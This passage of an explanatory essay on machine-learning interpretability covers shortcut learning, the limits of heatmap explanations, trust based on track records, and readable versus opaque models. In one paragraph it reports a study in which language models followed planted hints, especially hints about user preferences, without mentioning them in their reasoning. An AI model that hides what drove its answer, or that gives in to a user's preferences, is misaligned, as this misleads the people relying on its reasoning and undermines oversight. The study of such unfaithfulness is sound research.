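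Researchers call such a pattern a shortcut. A linear score trained on the same scans would also give the marker a large weight, so opacity does not cause shortcuts. But a doctor who read the linear score would see that weight. A deep network outputs only "sick", and the doctor cannot tell from that whether the output depends on the lungs or on the marker.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, give a real example in which the worse model had the higher test accuracy. Their classifier sorted online newsgroup messages by whether they were about Christianity or atheism. The word "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism group, though the word has nothing to do with atheism. They trained a second classifier after removing many such words, then tried both on web pages about religion from other sources.

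| Classifier | Accuracy on held-back messages | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Trained on cleaned data | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Ribeiro and colleagues recruited people online who knew something about religion but were not machine-learning experts. When they saw which words had influenced each classifier, most could tell which one would do better in the real world. Other volunteers improved the original classifier by marking words for deletion, each taking less than four minutes per round. Explanations worked well here partly because the features were words, and a non-expert can see that "Posting" is a poor reason to call a message atheist.

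### Shortcuts and how people found them

Models that rely on shortcuts are nicknamed "Clever Hans" predictors, after a horse that seemed able to do arithmetic around 1900. Samek and Müller recount that Hans gave the right answer about 90 per cent of the time by watching the questioner's reactions.

The best-known example also involves horses. In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared two image classifiers, a deep network and an older non-linear method, on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. Both did very well on the test images. The researchers then made heatmaps, which are feature attributions drawn over a picture. For some horse photographs, the deep network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, but the older classifier's highlighted the lower left corner.

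About a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright tag. According to Samek and Müller, the organisers and participants of the competition that used these photographs overlooked the tags for years. To check that the older classifier relied on the tags, Lapuschkin and colleagues cut them out of horse pictures, and the classifier became much less sure that the pictures showed horses. When they pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse". Removing the tag hardly affected the deep network.

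Nobody can inspect thousands of heatmaps one by one, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also had a computer group similar ones. The older classifier's heatmaps for horses formed four groups. One centred on horses and riders, another on hurdles and other riding equipment, and the other two on the tag, one in upright pictures and one in wide pictures. The grouping also exposed a shortcut in the deep network that the researchers had missed when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 categories themselves. The network accepted only square pictures, so software filled in the borders of the others. For aeroplanes, this filling was usually plain blue, and the network had partly learned to recognise aeroplanes by it. Changing the filling strongly affected the network's answers.

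Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a shortcut into their husky and wolf experiment. They trained a classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight predictions were correct, and the two errors were on a wolf without snow and a husky in snow.

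At first, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, and 12 mentioned that it might be using snow or the background. The researchers then showed the same pictures with explanations highlighting the parts that had influenced each answer. Afterward, only 3 students trusted the classifier, and 25 mentioned the background.

This experiment is often cited as evidence about deep networks in general. Samek and Müller, for example, write that current networks tell wolves from huskies mainly by the snow, but the experiment shows this only for a classifier designed to fail. It had no comparison group, so some students may have noticed the snow simply because they looked at the pictures a second time. The students also never saw a sound classifier, so we cannot tell whether the explanations would have lowered their trust in one as well.

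*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports a more careful version of the experiment, in which people had to predict the classifier's answers. One group saw uninformative explanations, to control for the possibility that any explanation would make people pay more attention. The uninformative explanations made people worse at predicting the classifier's answers, which suggests that a wrong explanation can be worse than none.

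In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. Caruana and colleagues described in 2015 how one of these models, which consisted of readable rules, had learned that asthma lowers a patient's risk. Doctors recognised that patients with asthma had died less often in the data because hospitals treated them more aggressively, often in intensive care. If a hospital had relied on the model to send such patients home, they would have lost the treatment that had lowered their risk. The researchers decided against using the most accurate model, a neural network, because it might have learned the same pattern, or others that nobody could see.

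Testing the pneumonia model at a second hospital would probably not have revealed the problem, because that hospital would also have given asthma patients extra care. The pattern would have failed only once doctors acted on it. This makes it a more dangerous shortcut than the marker, which fails as soon as a hospital with different practices uses the model.

The chest-scan models for COVID-19 failed in the same way as the marker rule. Grote (2023) reports in *The Allure of Simplicity* that DeGrave, Janizek and Lee examined several in 2021 and found that many relied on text printed on the X-rays, the edges of the image or the position of the patient's shoulders. Developers had often taken the scans of COVID patients from one source and the other scans from another, so anything that differed between the sources helped to predict the disease. DeGrave and colleagues found that accuracy dropped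 sharply on scans from other hospitals, then used heatmaps and altered images to find out why. The drop in accuracy alone would have been reason enough not to use the models, but developers could not have learned from it what to fix.

### Can explanations reveal a shortcut nobody suspects?

Success stories are weak evidence that explanations find shortcuts, because researchers seldom publish the cases where an explanation missed one. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) therefore planted shortcuts and tested whether explanations revealed them. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background to the pictures in one category, then trained networks on the altered data.

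They first confirmed that each network had learned its shortcut. They added the tag to pictures that the network had not placed in the tagged category and measured how often its answer changed to that category. A network was classed as relying on the shortcut if this happened more than 85 per cent of the time, and as sound if it happened less than 10 per cent of the time for every category and every planted pattern.

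When Adebayo and colleagues knew what to look for, heatmaps highlighted tags and stripes in networks that relied on them, but were unreliable for the blurred background. The heatmaps also highlighted tags in networks that ignored them. The researchers scored each heatmap by its similarity to an ideal one that marked only the tag, with 1 meaning identical. For the dog photographs, the four heatmap methods scored between 0.71 and 0.88 for networks that relied on the tag and between 0.73 and 0.81 for networks that ignored it, so someone who saw a highlighted tag could not have told whether the network relied on it.

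They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. Only some were warned that the model might rely on a misleading pattern. The table gives the median ratings.

| What people saw | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning |
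|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, people who saw any kind of explanation gave the shortcut model a median rating of 3, which is neutral. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method was effective unless people knew about the shortcut. That may be slightly too harsh, since people who saw only the predictions gave the same model a 4. Heatmaps and concept scores therefore made people more cautious about the bad model, and they did not lower ratings of the good one. But a neutral rating would not stop a hospital from using a defective model. Only people who had been warned and saw concept scores tended to reject the shortcut model, and these scores require someone to name the suspicious concept beforehand.

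*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the negative conclusion and argues that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown shortcuts. It compares the explanations of models that have a shortcut with those of models without one. This may show that the explanations contain useful information, but a hospital that buys a single model usually has no shortcut-free version to compare it with, and its doctors may not notice a difference that a computer can measure.

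Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, revisited the horse classifier to ask whether its heatmap had really shown what the classifier had learned. They trained networks on three versions of a dataset with 4,800 pictures each of cats and dogs. In the first, 80 per cent of the dog pictures and 20 per cent of the cat pictures had a translucent watermark. In the second, half of each had it, so the watermark did not help distinguish cats from dogs. The third had no watermarks.

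The table gives the chance that a network rates a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture. Guessing would give 0.50.

| Watermarks in the training pictures | Test pictures like the training pictures | Test pictures with watermarks on half of each animal |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| On half of each animal | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| None | 0.90 | 0.87 |

The network trained with watermarks mostly on dogs had clearly learned the shortcut, since it scored best while the shortcut worked and worst once it stopped working. Yet all five heatmap methods gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance in all three kinds of network, and the most in networks trained without watermarks. If heatmaps showed what a network had learned, the watermark would have stood out much more in the first network than in the others. When Clark and colleagues compared the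 two kinds of network trained with watermarks, whether the watermark had been informative explained only 2 to 3 per cent of the variation in its importance.

The heatmaps looked much like the output of a simple edge-finding filter that uses no information about the network. Clark and colleagues also stored the same pictures with large numbers for dark pixels instead of bright ones and retrained the networks, which were about as accurate as before. For three of the five methods, the watermark now tended to lower the importance they assigned to an area. The methods seem to respond mainly to how bright or striking an area is.

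Even a correct heatmap could mislead a developer. If a watermark covers a dog's fur, a good network may have to process the watermark to subtract it and detect the fur underneath. The watermark then affects the network's output without being a shortcut, and a developer who "corrected" this would make the network worse.

Clark and colleagues conclude that researchers should re-examine earlier successes, including the horse classifier. Their result weakens those successes but doesn't prove that the horse heatmap was a coincidence. The deep network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider instead of the tag, which should have stood out there too if only striking details mattered. Clark and colleagues also tested only one type of network, with the methods' standard settings. The heatmap only suggested where to look. Cutting out the tag and pasting it onto the Ferrari showed that the classifier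 relied on it, and this evidence doesn't depend on heatmaps being reliable.

Other methods look for shortcuts directly in a model's behaviour. *UNMASK* (2026) does this for models that classify text. It takes a candidate feature, such as a particular word, and looks at cases where the feature is present but the answer that usually goes with it is wrong. In the hospital example, these are the 100 healthy patients with a marker. If the model classifies them as sick much more often than patients without a marker, it probably relies on the marker. UNMASK then tests the features that pass this screening on altered texts. The screening would find nothing if every sick patient and no healthy patient had a marker, because there would be no healthy patients with a marker to examine. UNMASK also needs a list of candidate features, which is easier to draw up for words than for anything that might appear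 in a scan.

Like heatmaps, a language model's own account of whether it used a shortcut can miss real shortcuts and raise false alarms. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) put hints into questions for 11 models, in more than 9,000 test cases. The models' reasoning almost never mentioned the hints unprompted, though the models acknowledged them when asked directly. Instructing the models to report all hints made them report more, including some that did not exist, and lowered their accuracy. Hints about what the user would prefer were the most worrying, because the models followed them most often and mentioned them least.

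### Trusting a record instead of an explanation

If explanations are such poor detectors, it might be better to judge models by their results instead. The philosopher Alex John London made this case for medicine in 2019. Doctors have long prescribed lithium as a mood stabiliser although nobody is certain why it works, and their trust is warranted because trials have shown that it does. Theories about why a treatment should work have often been wrong, so doctors give them less weight than trials. London would judge models the same way, preferably with randomised trials, which assign some patients at random to care that uses the model and compare their outcomes with those of the other patients. Grote counts it in this view's favour that models are judged on patients' health as well as accuracy, because a more accurate diagnosis does not always lead to a better outcome.

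Durán and Jongsma (2021) defend a similar position but base trust on how a model has been built and checked. They look for validation, tests of whether the model still works when conditions vary, a history of successful and unsuccessful uses, and expert knowledge. Grote finds these conditions sensible but too vague to apply. Their formal definition is also weak, because it requires only that a reliable model be more likely to be right than an unreliable one, so a model slightly better than a very poor predecessor would pass.

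Shen goes further and argues that being able to interpret a model is neither necessary nor sufficient for trusting it. People already trust things whose workings they cannot see. Doctors use electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work, and patients with a new pacemaker check their pulse at first but gradually stop. Shen starts from Jacovi and colleagues' idea of a contract, which concerns what the model does. Anyone who can run the model on whatever data they like can find that out without looking inside. Looking inside a complicated model is not enough either, just as reading a long program does not spare programmers from testing it.

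The conclusion follows if people can run the model under the conditions they care about, but often they can't. Staff at the first hospital could run the marker model on every scan they have and still see an accuracy of 90 per cent. To find the problem, they would have to get scans from elsewhere or think of adding and removing the marker. They also couldn't test every possible case, because even 50 yes-or-no features allow far too many combinations.

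Shen admits that testing can require enormous effort and that understanding a model can save some of it. For example, a developer who learns that an image classifier recognises chocolate sauce by the spoon in the picture can predict, without collecting new photographs, that it will fail on sauce without a spoon. This kind of insight is more useful for ruling a model out than for approving it, because one bad reason is enough to predict failures, but dozens of good reasons do not guarantee that the model will perform well. An explanation may also be wrong, so people who rely on one have to decide whether to trust the explanation as well as the model.

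Grote's main reply to London is that trials of drugs and trials of models support different conclusions. If a drug trial includes all the relevant groups of patients, its results often carry over to other hospitals, although philosophers dispute how far. A model can fail at another hospital in the same city because the staff label data differently or use another camera. Grote mentions a model for detecting diabetic eye disease that outperformed specialists during development but couldn't use many of the images taken at a hospital in Thailand because the lighting was poor. Doctors can also tell little from a model's average accuracy about whether it is right about a particular patient, and those who know only its track record can do little except defer to it.

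This is a strong objection to trusting a model everywhere on the basis of one trial, but a weaker one to a hospital relying on a model that it tests on its own patients and keeps checking. The staff in Thailand could see that images were unusable without knowing how the model worked. Grote accepts that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to generalise well, and recommends heatmaps only as a rough guide that may expose glaring shortcuts.

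The pneumonia model is harder to reconcile with London's view. Past records at almost any hospital would have supported the model, and the only performance test that could have exposed its mistake was a trial in which doctors acted on its predictions. Such a trial would have put patients with asthma at risk, but a doctor could find the mistake safely by reading one rule. A record of good performance can justify trust when conditions stay the same, mistakes come to light quickly and each mistake does limited harm. When any of these is missing, understanding how the model works becomes more valuable, although current explanations often fail to provide that understanding.

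## Whether a readable model can be as accurate as an opaque one

Instead of explaining an opaque model, a bank could replace it with a readable one. The refused applicant could then check the sum, the loan officer could add back the points lost for late payments that were the bank's fault, and an examiner could find a bad rule by reading it, as doctors did with the asthma rule in the pneumonia model. This would make all three demands much easier to meet, though the bank could still keep the model secret, and people can miss a model's mistakes even when they can see its weights, as they did with the three-bathroom apartment. If the readable model also predicted just as well, the bank's decisions would be opaque only because it had chosen an opaque model.

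### Breiman's dilemma

Many people assume that a readable model has to be less accurate. Leo Breiman, the statistician who developed random forests, made the best-known case for this view. In *Statistical Modeling* (2001), he urged statisticians to stop relying only on equations meant to describe how nature produced the data, and to use a wider range of tools.

Breiman gave single decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and random forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. The prediction grades came from comparisons like these, which show the percentage of test cases each model got wrong.

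| Dataset | Random forest | Single tree |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 24.2% | 25.3% |
| Types of glass | 22.0% | 30.4% |
| Breast cancer | 2.9% | 5.9% |
| Handwritten digits | 6.2% | 17.1% |
| Letters | 3.4% | 12.4% |

Breiman concluded that simple models are not the most accurate ones and called this conflict the Occam dilemma, after the principle that simpler is better. He advised aiming for accuracy first and then trying to understand the model, which is the order that post-hoc explanation follows.

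Rudin (2025) replies in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that Breiman's simple models were too weak a test of how accurate simple models can be. The single trees came from CART, a 1984 program that picks its questions by rules of thumb and doesn't search for the best tree overall. CART's failure to find an accurate small tree does not show that none exists, and computers can now find such trees in seconds or minutes.

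Linear scores were an equally weak test. A linear score for the risk of reoffending has to change by the same amount with every year of age, while Rudin would expect the risk to fall with age and then level off. A generalised additive model can represent this:

score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Each f can be any curve, but the features do not interact, so an applicant can read the points for each feature off its graph and add them up.

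### Must explanations of a black box be wrong?

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. If an explanation matched the black box on every input, it could replace the black box. An explanation simpler than the model must therefore be wrong for some inputs. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) similarly call post-hoc explanations approximations and contrast them with readable models, which describe their own logic exactly.

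Suppose a bank explains its random forest with a short list of rules that matches the forest's decision for 90 per cent of applicants. For the other 10 per cent, the list gives reasons for a decision the forest did not make, and applicants cannot tell which group they are in.

The argument works against explanations that imitate the whole model, but not against counterfactual explanations, which can be exactly true. However, a bank can choose the counterfactuals that suit it, which is still a good reason to prefer a readable model if it is accurate enough.

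### The Rashomon set

Rudin's case that readable models can be accurate enough starts from another idea in Breiman's essay, that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. Breiman called this the "Rashomon effect", after the Japanese film *Rashomon*, in which four people give very different accounts of the same events. For example, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five variables out of 30 for a linear model. Many of the resulting models may have errors within 1 per cent of the lowest, and each gives a different picture of which variables matter. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times from different random weights and found 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error.

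The Rashomon set contains all the models of a given type that are nearly as good as the best one:

error(f) ≤ lowest error + ε

*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) argues that a large Rashomon set is likely to contain a simple model. The Rashomon set is the set of models whose error is within ε of the best model's, where ε is the extra error the user will accept. Suppose a bank uses a score with two weights and would prefer them to be whole numbers, so that its officers can add up the points on paper. If each axis of a sheet of graph paper represents one weight, every possible score is a point, and the whole-number scores are the points where the grid lines cross. No point is more than 0.71 units from a crossing, so if the area of good scores has room for a circle with that radius, it contains a whole-number score. If it has room for ten such circles that don't overlap,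 it contains at least ten whole-number scores.

*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) gives the general version. If every complex model has a simple model within some distance δ, the Rashomon set contains at least as many simple models as the number of separate balls of radius δ that fit inside it. This result depends on that condition. For example, no additive model comes close to the income network, whose output depends on the gap between two incomes, so a large set of good models around that network need not include an additive one.

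A Rashomon set is hard to measure directly, but *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) reports a rule of thumb. If several very different kinds of model perform about equally well, the set is probably large, and a search for a simple model is more likely to succeed.

Rudin argues that noise makes these sets of about equally accurate models large. Two loan applicants may give identical answers on a form, and then one loses their job and defaults. No model can predict both outcomes correctly from the form alone. Complex models trained on such data tend to fit chance patterns in past loans, so developers have to use simpler models, many of which are about equally accurate. There is little noise of this kind in computer vision and language (a picture of a chair always shows a chair), and Rudin accepts that very complex networks dominate those fields.

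Breiman's figures fit this distinction fairly well. On the diabetes data, where even the forest was wrong about a quarter of the time, the single tree did almost as well. On letters and digits, the single tree made about three times as many mistakes as the forest. The glass data are an exception, but they have only 214 samples in six classes, so the errors may come more from a lack of data than from noise.

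### Tables of named variables

Readable models compete best with opaque ones on tables of named variables, such as loan applications and medical records. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites a much earlier finding by David Hand that simple models often achieve over 90 per cent of the predictive power of complex ones. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (2024), Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues compared seven types of additive model with seven common machine-learning models on 20 datasets. After 68,500 runs, they concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability for this kind of data.

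In January 2026, Billa and colleagues published what they believe is the largest comparison of readable models, covering 16 methods and 216 datasets. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) did best overall. An EBM is an additive model built by boosting, sometimes with a few extra terms for pairs of features. On the 137 datasets that required predicting a number, only symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, came close to it. On the 79 datasets with yes-or-no answers, the EBM had a slight lead and most of the other methods were hard to tell apart. We would expect such similar results if many of these datasets have large Rashomon sets.

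A method that searches for the best small decision tree produced much smaller, more readable trees than the ordinary method, with similar accuracy, but took about 100 times as long to train. Billa and colleagues did not test any opaque models, so their results can help a bank choose between readable models but do not show how much accuracy it would lose by using one instead of an opaque model.

TabArena, a public benchmark, does include both kinds. *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (2026) describes it as a set of 51 tasks in which every method is tested on identical splits of the data. *TabAbax* (2026) gives results from November 2026 for 99 methods and settings, including these:

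| Model | Readable? | Elo rating | Gap to best, classification | Gap to best, regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | No | 1,957 | 6% | 1% |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | No | 1,336 | 20% | 11% |
| EBM | Yes | 1,220 | 23% | 17% |
| Random forest | No | 1,138 | 26% | 16% |
| Linear model | Yes | 949 | 33% | 39% |

The Elo rating, borrowed from chess, reflects how often a model beats the others. A lead of 400 points means a model should win on about ten datasets for each one it loses. The gap to best is how much lower the best method's error was than the model's, averaged over the datasets. Classification predicts a category, and regression predicts a number.

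The readable EBM now rates higher than the random forest, which Breiman gave an A+ for prediction. It is still behind XGBoost, though only slightly in classification. If the best method's error were 100, XGBoost would average roughly 126 and the EBM 129. The gap is larger in regression, at about 113 for XGBoost and 120 for the EBM, though this is based on only 13 datasets.

Kumo-Tabular is far ahead of both, at about 106 in classification and 101 in regression. This tabular foundation model is a network trained in advance that takes the bank's old loans as part of its input and predicts without further training on them. In 2025, Rudin wrote that complex neural networks had made no progress on many noisy problems because they could not. The TabArena results are evidence against extending that claim to tabular data in general.

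The average accuracy gap over 51 tasks is weak evidence about loans in particular, because the gap may be close to zero on some tasks. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), additive models are likely to lose accuracy where interactions among many features dominate, but to remain competitive on small tabular datasets.

### Images and language

An additive model of a photograph would have one graph per pixel, which wouldn't help anyone understand it, so developers have to make the neural network itself more readable. In 2019, a group including Rudin built a network that identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training photographs, then adding up the similarities. It was about as accurate as comparable ordinary networks. *Interpretable Machine Learning* holds that readable designs can solve standard image benchmarks. In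 the bird network, however, a deep network still computes the similarities, so people can see which two wings it matched but not why it rated them as similar.

OpenAI has tried to make a whole language model readable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each unit had few connections.

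They then gave the models 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to end a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while leaving it able to do the task. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One unit detects an opening quotation mark, and another indicates whether it is single or double. A later part of the network uses the first unit to find the mark and copies the second unit's value, so the model outputs the matching closing mark.

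Another circuit determines whether a list in the code needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues realised that a very long list would dilute this average, and they correctly predicted that the model would then close nested lists with too few brackets. Very long lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability. The successful prediction is better evidence that they understood the circuit than a plausible label for a unit would be, because the prediction could have failed.

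The work is still far from producing a readable language model. The researchers chose three circuits that looked simple, and each took about a day to interpret. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) has since found that many of the remaining weights in such models can be understood individually, which is not true of ordinary models.

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. Making a network of a given size sparser makes it more readable but worse at predicting text. Making the network larger while keeping the same number of non-zero weights improves both readability and prediction, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They consider it infeasible to use this method to train a readable model as capable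 as the leading ones.

They suggest using sparse models to study ordinary ones instead. In one test, they linked a sparse model to an ordinary one, changed the sparse model's value for the type of quotation mark, and translated that change into the ordinary model. The ordinary model then became much more likely to output a single quotation mark.

For now, a company that needs the abilities of a leading language model seems to have no readable alternative. But it may not need them for the decision itself. A bank could use a language model to extract figures from payslips and letters, have an employee check them, and base the decision on a readable score.

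### Readable models with correlated inputs

A readable model can also mislead people, especially when its inputs are correlated. Suppose every applicant in the bank's records stated their income honestly, so the stated income always equals the income on the payslips. These three scores then give identical results for every old loan:

- 5 × stated income
- 2.5 × stated income + 2.5 × payslip income
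- 10 × stated income − 5 × payslip income

The third score seems to show that a higher documented income makes people less creditworthy. The bank could not tell from the old loans which score to prefer, but the choice matters for an applicant who states an income of 4,000 and has payslips for 3,000. With incomes in thousands, the three scores give that applicant 20, 17.5 and 25 points.

Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, show that this can happen with less extreme correlations. They generated artificial data in which the outcome depended directly on three of seven variables, then trained additive models on different sets of variables. The typical error was 0.528 with the correct three variables and 0.539 when they replaced one of the three with a correlated variable with no direct effect. A developer would have little reason to reject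 the second model, although its graphs show the wrong cause. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs*, found that additive models trained in different ways can learn different things and give contradictory explanations.

This affects the refused applicant less than it would a researcher. Whichever of the three scores the bank used correctly shows how it reached its decision, but none is a safe guide to why people repay loans. The applicant may still object that another equally accurate score would have led the bank to approve the loan. Zhang and colleagues suggest giving experts several good models to choose from.

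### When a small gap matters

If a bank decides a million applications a year, a loss of one percentage point in accuracy means 10,000 more wrong decisions. In medicine, the same loss could lead to deaths. However, a small lead on the test set does not always carry over to new data. The rule that relied on hospital markers beat a sound model by five points at the first hospital and was useless at the second.

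Being able to read a model can also help people make it more accurate. In an interview with Scallan (2026) for *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, Rudin discussed her work on New York's power grid, where some records dated back to the 1880s. A black box had recommended repairs that made no sense. When Rudin switched to very simple models, the power engineers could read them and helped correct both the models and the data, and accuracy rose well above that of the black boxes. Corrected data might have improved a black box too, so the example supports using readable models during development more than it supports always choosing one as the final model.

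Rudin argues in the interview that, for many high-stakes problems, including loans, criminal risk and much of healthcare, the data are too noisy to support complex models. Rudin and colleagues have proved that, under very general conditions, simple models will then perform as well as complex ones. Rudin says developers can also search a Rashomon set for a model that meets a fairness requirement, or use the set to check which variables matter in every good model and which matter only in some. The check on variables would expose the problem with the three income scores, because payslip income is missing from one and has opposite effects in the other two.

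This position is plausible for loans, but neither the theory nor an average over 51 other tasks can show whether it holds for a particular bank. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* recommends starting with simple models, moving to additive and then more complex ones, and measuring the gain at each step. The bank could do this with its own records by comparing an EBM with the best opaque model it can find, testing both on the same held-back loans.
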